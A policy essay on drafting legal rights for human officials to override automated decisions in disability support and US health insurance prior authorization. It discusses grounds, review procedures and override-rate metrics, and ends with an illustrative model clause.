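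An override requirement also has to define an automated decision. US states that regulate health insurers' software define it differently, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. The laws in California, Illinois and Texas cover rules-based algorithms as well as AI, while those in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. Some people told the commission that inconsistent definitions could overregulate basic tools. Patient advocates replied that a narrow definition would overlook the harm that simple rules can do. For example, a law that covers only AI might not apply to Australia's rule-based aged care tool.

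The power to override could go to the assessor, the official who signs the decision, a specialist team or an outside body. An assessor has met the person, but hundreds of assessors will use the power unevenly. Machledt and Edwards describe two states that used the same home care assessment. Virginia gave the work to more than 500 case managers with minimal training, while Oregon gave it to a small, highly trained team that did nothing else. Oregon's results were far more consistent. The comparison covers only assessments, but the same would probably hold for overrides. However, nobody on a small team that works only from files has met the person. The law could let assessors propose an override and the team decide, as long as the team must speak to the person before refusing.

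### The grounds

| Ground | What the official has to establish | Does it cover the woman's 14 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An entry is false, or the system misapplied a rule | No, because every entry is true |
| Failure to accommodate | The result leaves out a need that arises from disability, and an adjustment would be reasonable | Yes, once someone asks about bad days |
| Clinical inappropriateness | The result is unsuitable in a professional's judgement | Yes, if a clinician says 14 hours is too little |
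| Inequity | The system treats a group worse without justification | Only after someone has compared many cases |

A clause that mentions only errors would cover the failures that are easiest to fix without an override. Doctors and nurses are familiar with the test of clinical inappropriateness, but it suits some needs better than others. Few clinicians would call it clinically inappropriate for someone to lack the help they need to get to work or visit friends.

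The Australian Ombudsman's proposed ground is wider because it also covers results that are not in the person's best interests. The phrase "best interests" is risky for disabled people because others have often decided what was good for them. The UN committee on the disability convention rejects it as a standard for adults and wants decisions to follow the person's will and preferences. A drafter could refer to "needs and preferences" instead.

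### Why inequity needs more than one file

An official can decide about accommodation by asking one person what the system left out, but inequity is a pattern across cases. When Wisconsin automated a test of whether people in a home care programme had an intellectual or developmental disability, hundreds received notices ending their services. Machledt and Edwards explain that the software wrongly excluded people who had a developmental disability without an intellectual one. Any one notice could have looked like an ordinary finding of ineligibility. Advocates worked out that the tool was misclassifying people with cerebral palsy and similar conditions. Officials could have overridden each result, but correcting the software would have dealt with all the cases and prevented new ones.

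A difference between group averages does not show how many hours any one person should get. In the invented audit, people with fluctuating conditions received 17 hours on average and people with stable conditions received 24. If officials added seven hours for everyone in the first group, the woman would have 21, four fewer than she needs, and some of the others would have more than they need. The finding is a reason to reopen each file and look for needs the form did not record.

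A law that lists inequity as a ground for override must therefore also require the agency to collect data about disability, compare results, correct the system and reopen past decisions. Machledt and Edwards propose putting part of this into contracts, which would require suppliers to fix systemic bias at once rather than in the next contract. Until the bias was fixed, every decision notice would describe the system's known problems.

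Bans on group data need careful wording for the same reason. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises an Alabama law that requires insurers to certify each year that their AI does not rely on group datasets and does not discriminate against groups of subscribers. The restriction on group datasets is meant to protect people from decisions based on averages, but nobody can check for discrimination against groups without data about them. A law can meet both aims if it keeps group data out of individual decisions and requires it for audits.

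### Who can start it

If only the affected person can ask for an override, most wrong decisions will stand. An example is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older and some disabled Americans. In 2024 the insurers refused 4.1 million requests for care in whole or in part, and only 11.5 per cent of those refusals were challenged, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. An override that only staff can start depends on an official noticing the problem. A clause can easily give the right to both, and to relatives, supporters and clinicians.

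It can also make the refusal itself the trigger, so that nobody has to ask.

### Systems that may approve but not refuse

US laws on prior authorization work this way. In prior authorization, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing certain care. The software checks the request against the insurer's criteria, then approves it or refers it to a person, who may approve it, approve part of it or refuse. By December 2025 seven states had passed laws on automation in this process, and six of them required a human to review every refusal, according to MACPAC. More states passed such laws in 2026.

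The arrangement is quick for most people, and one company reported a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. It also saves reviewers' time. At ten minutes per request, reviewing every Medicare Advantage request from 2024 would take about 8.8 million hours, while reviewing only the refused ones would take about 680,000 hours. The second figure would be somewhat higher in practice, because reviewers would also see requests that they went on to approve.

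Disability services would have to define "refusal" carefully. Existing rules for Medicaid plans cover any decision to authorise less than the doctor requested, such as approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions, and MACPAC wants the same rule where states run Medicaid directly. But someone who applies for home care usually asks for an assessment, not a number of hours, so an award of 14 hours could count as approval. The law could define a refusal as an award below a clinician's recommendation or below the person's previous award. It could also use the figure the applicant asks for, but applicants would soon learn to ask for the maximum, and officials would have to review nearly every case.

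Procedural refusals are another gap, because most of the state laws cover only decisions about medical necessity, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). One state told the commission that its system automatically refuses incomplete requests, although it explains why and asks the doctor to resubmit. A person's disability may be the reason a form is incomplete, or the reason it is late when the UK refuses a PIP claim over a late form.

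The laws also differ in what they expect of the reviewer. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), California lets only a competent licensed clinician make the final decision on medical necessity. The American Medical Association reports that Arizona's medical directors must review each refusal individually, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz objects that most of the bills he has seen require a human to sign off without specifying how much review is enough. Reviewers know that the software did not approve the requests it sends them, which may make them more inclined to refuse. An insurer could reduce this effect by also sending reviewers some requests that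 the software would have approved, much as DWP does with low-risk requests for advances.

People with unusual needs wait longer even if reviewers do their job well, because the software approves typical requests within seconds and puts the rest in a queue. An approve-only rule for disability services would therefore need a time limit for the human decision.

Nobody knows how much these laws help. MACPAC found no study that compares refusal rates, or wrongful refusals, with and without automation. It cites a Senate investigation which found that one Medicare Advantage plan's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 to 22.7 per cent between 2020 and 2022, while the plan was automating its process. Insurers say their software never refuses care, but Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that many insurers do not document their models'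 accuracy or test them for bias.

Medicare Advantage already requires a health professional to review refusals based on medical necessity. The overall refusal rate was 7.4 per cent in 2022, 6.4 per cent in 2023 and 7.7 per cent in 2024, with no obvious trend. In 2024, insurers changed about 380,000 refusals, or 80.7 per cent of those that people challenged. Some of the original requests may have lacked documents, and the refusals that people challenge are not typical. Human review before a refusal therefore does not prevent a large number of later reversals, but these figures don't show how many more there would have been without it.

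Two of the newer laws require reports that may provide better evidence. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, Washington requires annual reports on refusals made with AI, and Maryland requires quarterly reports of refusals and lets its insurance commissioner investigate significant increases. But state laws generally don't apply to employers that fund their own health plans, and those plans cover most workers who get insurance through their job. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to displace many state AI laws.

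### In the person's favour, or in either direction

The Australian override bill would let assessors raise a person's funding class but never lower it, so nobody would have to fear losing support by asking for an override. An agency that thought the system had granted too much would have to make a separate decision, with its own notice and appeal.

The phrase "in the person's favour" can be ambiguous. If a system grants home support and an official substitutes a place in a nursing home, the person receives more care but may strongly object. The law could avoid this ambiguity by defining "favour" in terms of what the person asked for.

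### Expertise and time

The Medicaid rule requires expertise in the person's "medical, behavioral health, or long-term services and supports needs". The reference to long-term services and supports is useful for disabled people because a neurologist may understand multiple sclerosis but have little idea how long it takes to help someone wash and dress. Illinois requires a "clinical peer", which suits a dispute about surgery better than one about home care.

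Expert reviewers can do little without enough time. An official who must finish 60 files in a seven-hour shift has seven minutes for each, enough to read the form but hardly enough for a conversation. Fixing a number of minutes in law would be clumsy, but when a file suggests an unmet need, the law can forbid the official to confirm the result without contacting the person. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A legislature could use these criteria to define an adequate review.

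### Support while the person waits

Suppose the woman already has 25 hours and a new system cuts them to 14. If the rule is that existing support continues until the review ends, she would keep all 25 hours until then. Medicaid generally keeps services in place if someone asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect, but the state may try to recover the cost if the person loses, which could deter anyone who couldn't repay it.

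A new applicant has no existing support to keep, so she would need an interim award, perhaps at the level her clinician recommends. If the review took six weeks, either she would go without 66 hours of care or the agency would risk paying for hours it later decided she did not need. Unlike her, the agency can shorten the review, which is a good reason for it to bear the cost of the delay.

### Reasons and records

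If officials have to justify overriding the system's result but not accepting it, accepting it is less work. Requiring reasons for both removes that difference. The agency should also record the requests it turns down, along with the system's result, the final decision, the ground and any fact the system left out. If it logged only successful overrides, the log would not show that an office had rejected every request about fluctuating symptoms.

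### The EU supervisor's checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns many of these choices into working arrangements. The EU's data protection supervisor wrote it so that EU institutions could assess their own systems, and says it is not a formal test of legal compliance. Its main requests include:

| Aspect | What the checklist asks for |
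|---|---|
| Authority | A job description that states the power to override, and a power to halt the whole system without reprisal |
| Time | A maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions |
| Second opinion | More than one person independently checking high-impact decisions, and a procedure for settling disagreements |
| Attention | Planted errors, rotation between tasks, and tests of how staff decide without the system |
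| Records | Analysis of every override, and samples that include both positive and negative outcomes |
| Learning | An investigation of root causes after a failure, and feedback from the people affected |

The sampling rule lets an agency find wrong results that people accepted, which it would never see by looking only at complaints. Planted errors can measure how many mistakes officials catch, but only mistakes of the kind the agency thinks to plant. A false date of birth would not show whether officials notice a failure to accommodate. To test that, the file should contain only true answers, plus a doctor's letter that mentions bad days.

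Two of the checklist's suggestions could work against a disabled person if an agency applied them carelessly. One is to display a confidence score, a measure of how certain the system is. The woman's 14 hours might come with a high score, since most people who gave the same answers need about that many. The other is to hide sensitive data that reviewers do not strictly need. A diagnosis is sensitive, but an official deciding on an accommodation may well need it.

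### What an override rate can hide

The checklist suggests reporting measures of oversight to management, such as the error detection rate and override frequency. It sets no target for either, but it warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has design deficiencies and should not go into use until the agency has dealt with the risks. A manager could easily conclude from this that overrides should be rare.

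Two invented offices show the problem. Each handles 10,000 decisions, of which the system gets 500 wrong, and each overrides 5 per cent.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong results corrected | 400 | 50 |
| Right results spoiled | 100 | 450 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 900 |

Both offices would meet a 5 per cent target, although one more than halves the number of wrong decisions and the other nearly doubles it. Officials could reach a minimum target by changing 14 hours to 14 and a half in cases that nobody would question. A maximum target would give them a reason to refuse a justified override late in the year. A falling override rate is also hard to interpret, because the agency may have improved its form or staff may have become afraid to disagree.

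The denominator of a refusal rate can also mislead. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8 per cent of Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance 4.2 per cent, according to KFF. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members.

Override counts are more useful when an agency breaks them down by the grounds for the override and the type of need. If 30 of 40 overrides in a month concern fluctuating symptoms, the form probably needs another question.

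### Two American proposals

The National Health Law Program and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, both want public agencies to treat disabled people more fairly, but they focus on different stages. Machledt and Edwards, writing for the National Health Law Program, recommend manual overrides and an exceptions process with deadlines and constitutional protections. Agencies would have to specify who can change a result and how to reach that person, and an ombudsman could help people and collect reports of common problems.

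Anex-Ries and Aboulafia (2025), in *Recommendations for Policymakers and Public Administrators to Advance Responsible AI Governance Practices*, focus on what agencies do before and alongside a system's use. They want agencies to test for disability discrimination, consult disabled people, involve senior disability officials in buying and running systems, and publish accessible lists of the systems in use. They also warn against treating disability as one category. A tool that processes speech may fail deaf people in one way and people with speech differences in another, so each risk needs its own assessment.

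The brief does not propose an override, a human review or an appeal. It is a short document for administrators, so the omission may not mean opposition. A disability official who saw the care form before the agency bought the system might have asked about bad days, and the woman would then not have needed an override. But once she has her 14 hours, the brief gives her no way to change them.

The exceptions process would let people show that they meet the criteria for a service despite the system's result. But the woman could not show that where the law makes the formula itself the criterion, as in Australian aged care.

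### A weak clause and a fuller one

The first example clause reads, in full, "A human shall be able to override any automated decision." An agency could comply by giving one supervisor an override button. The supervisor would not have to look at the woman's file. If the woman complained, the supervisor could check the form, find every entry true and leave her hours at 14 without giving a reason. If benefit law fixed the result, the agency might argue that the clause applied only to the software. The supervisor could also lower the woman's hours to 12, because the clause does not forbid it.

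The following alternative is an illustration drafted for this comparison. No law contains it.

1. An authorised officer may replace an automated decision about a person's support, even if another law fixes the system's result.
2. The officer must consider doing so if the person, anyone helping them or the file indicates that a fact is wrong, that the result leaves out a need arising from disability, or that a finding under paragraph 7 applies to the person.
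3. The officer must understand the type of need concerned or consult someone who does, and must hear from the person in a way the person can use before leaving the result unchanged.
4. The officer may not use this power to reduce support or to impose support that the person does not want.
5. The officer must decide within 14 days. Existing support continues until then, and a new applicant receives interim support at the level a clinician recommends. The agency may not reclaim its cost.
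6. The officer must give written reasons for changing the result or leaving it. The person may appeal in either case, and the appeal body may set the amount.
7. Each year the agency must compare results for people with different disabilities, correct any unjustified disadvantage and reopen the decisions it affected.

Under this clause the woman could telephone, or ask a friend to write, and explain that on bad days she cannot get out of bed without help. Paragraph 2 would require the officer to consider that need, and paragraph 1 would allow a figure different from the formula's. If her clinician recommended 25 hours, she would receive them during the 14-day wait instead of missing 22 hours of care.

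She might still lose some of her 25 hours. The officer could accept that the form left out her bad days and still decide that 21 hours would meet her needs. But the officer would have to explain the figure, and the appeal body, unlike a tribunal that can only send a plan back, could replace it. A legislature that wanted more certainty could change "must consider doing so" to "must do so", perhaps with an exception for adjustments that would impose a disproportionate burden.

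Paragraph 2 would not help someone with the same condition who never complained and whose file no official opened. That person would have to rely on paragraph 7, and might wait up to a year for the comparison and longer for a new decision. An approve-only rule could bring the case to an officer sooner, but only if the law counted 14 hours as a refusal whenever a clinician had recommended more.
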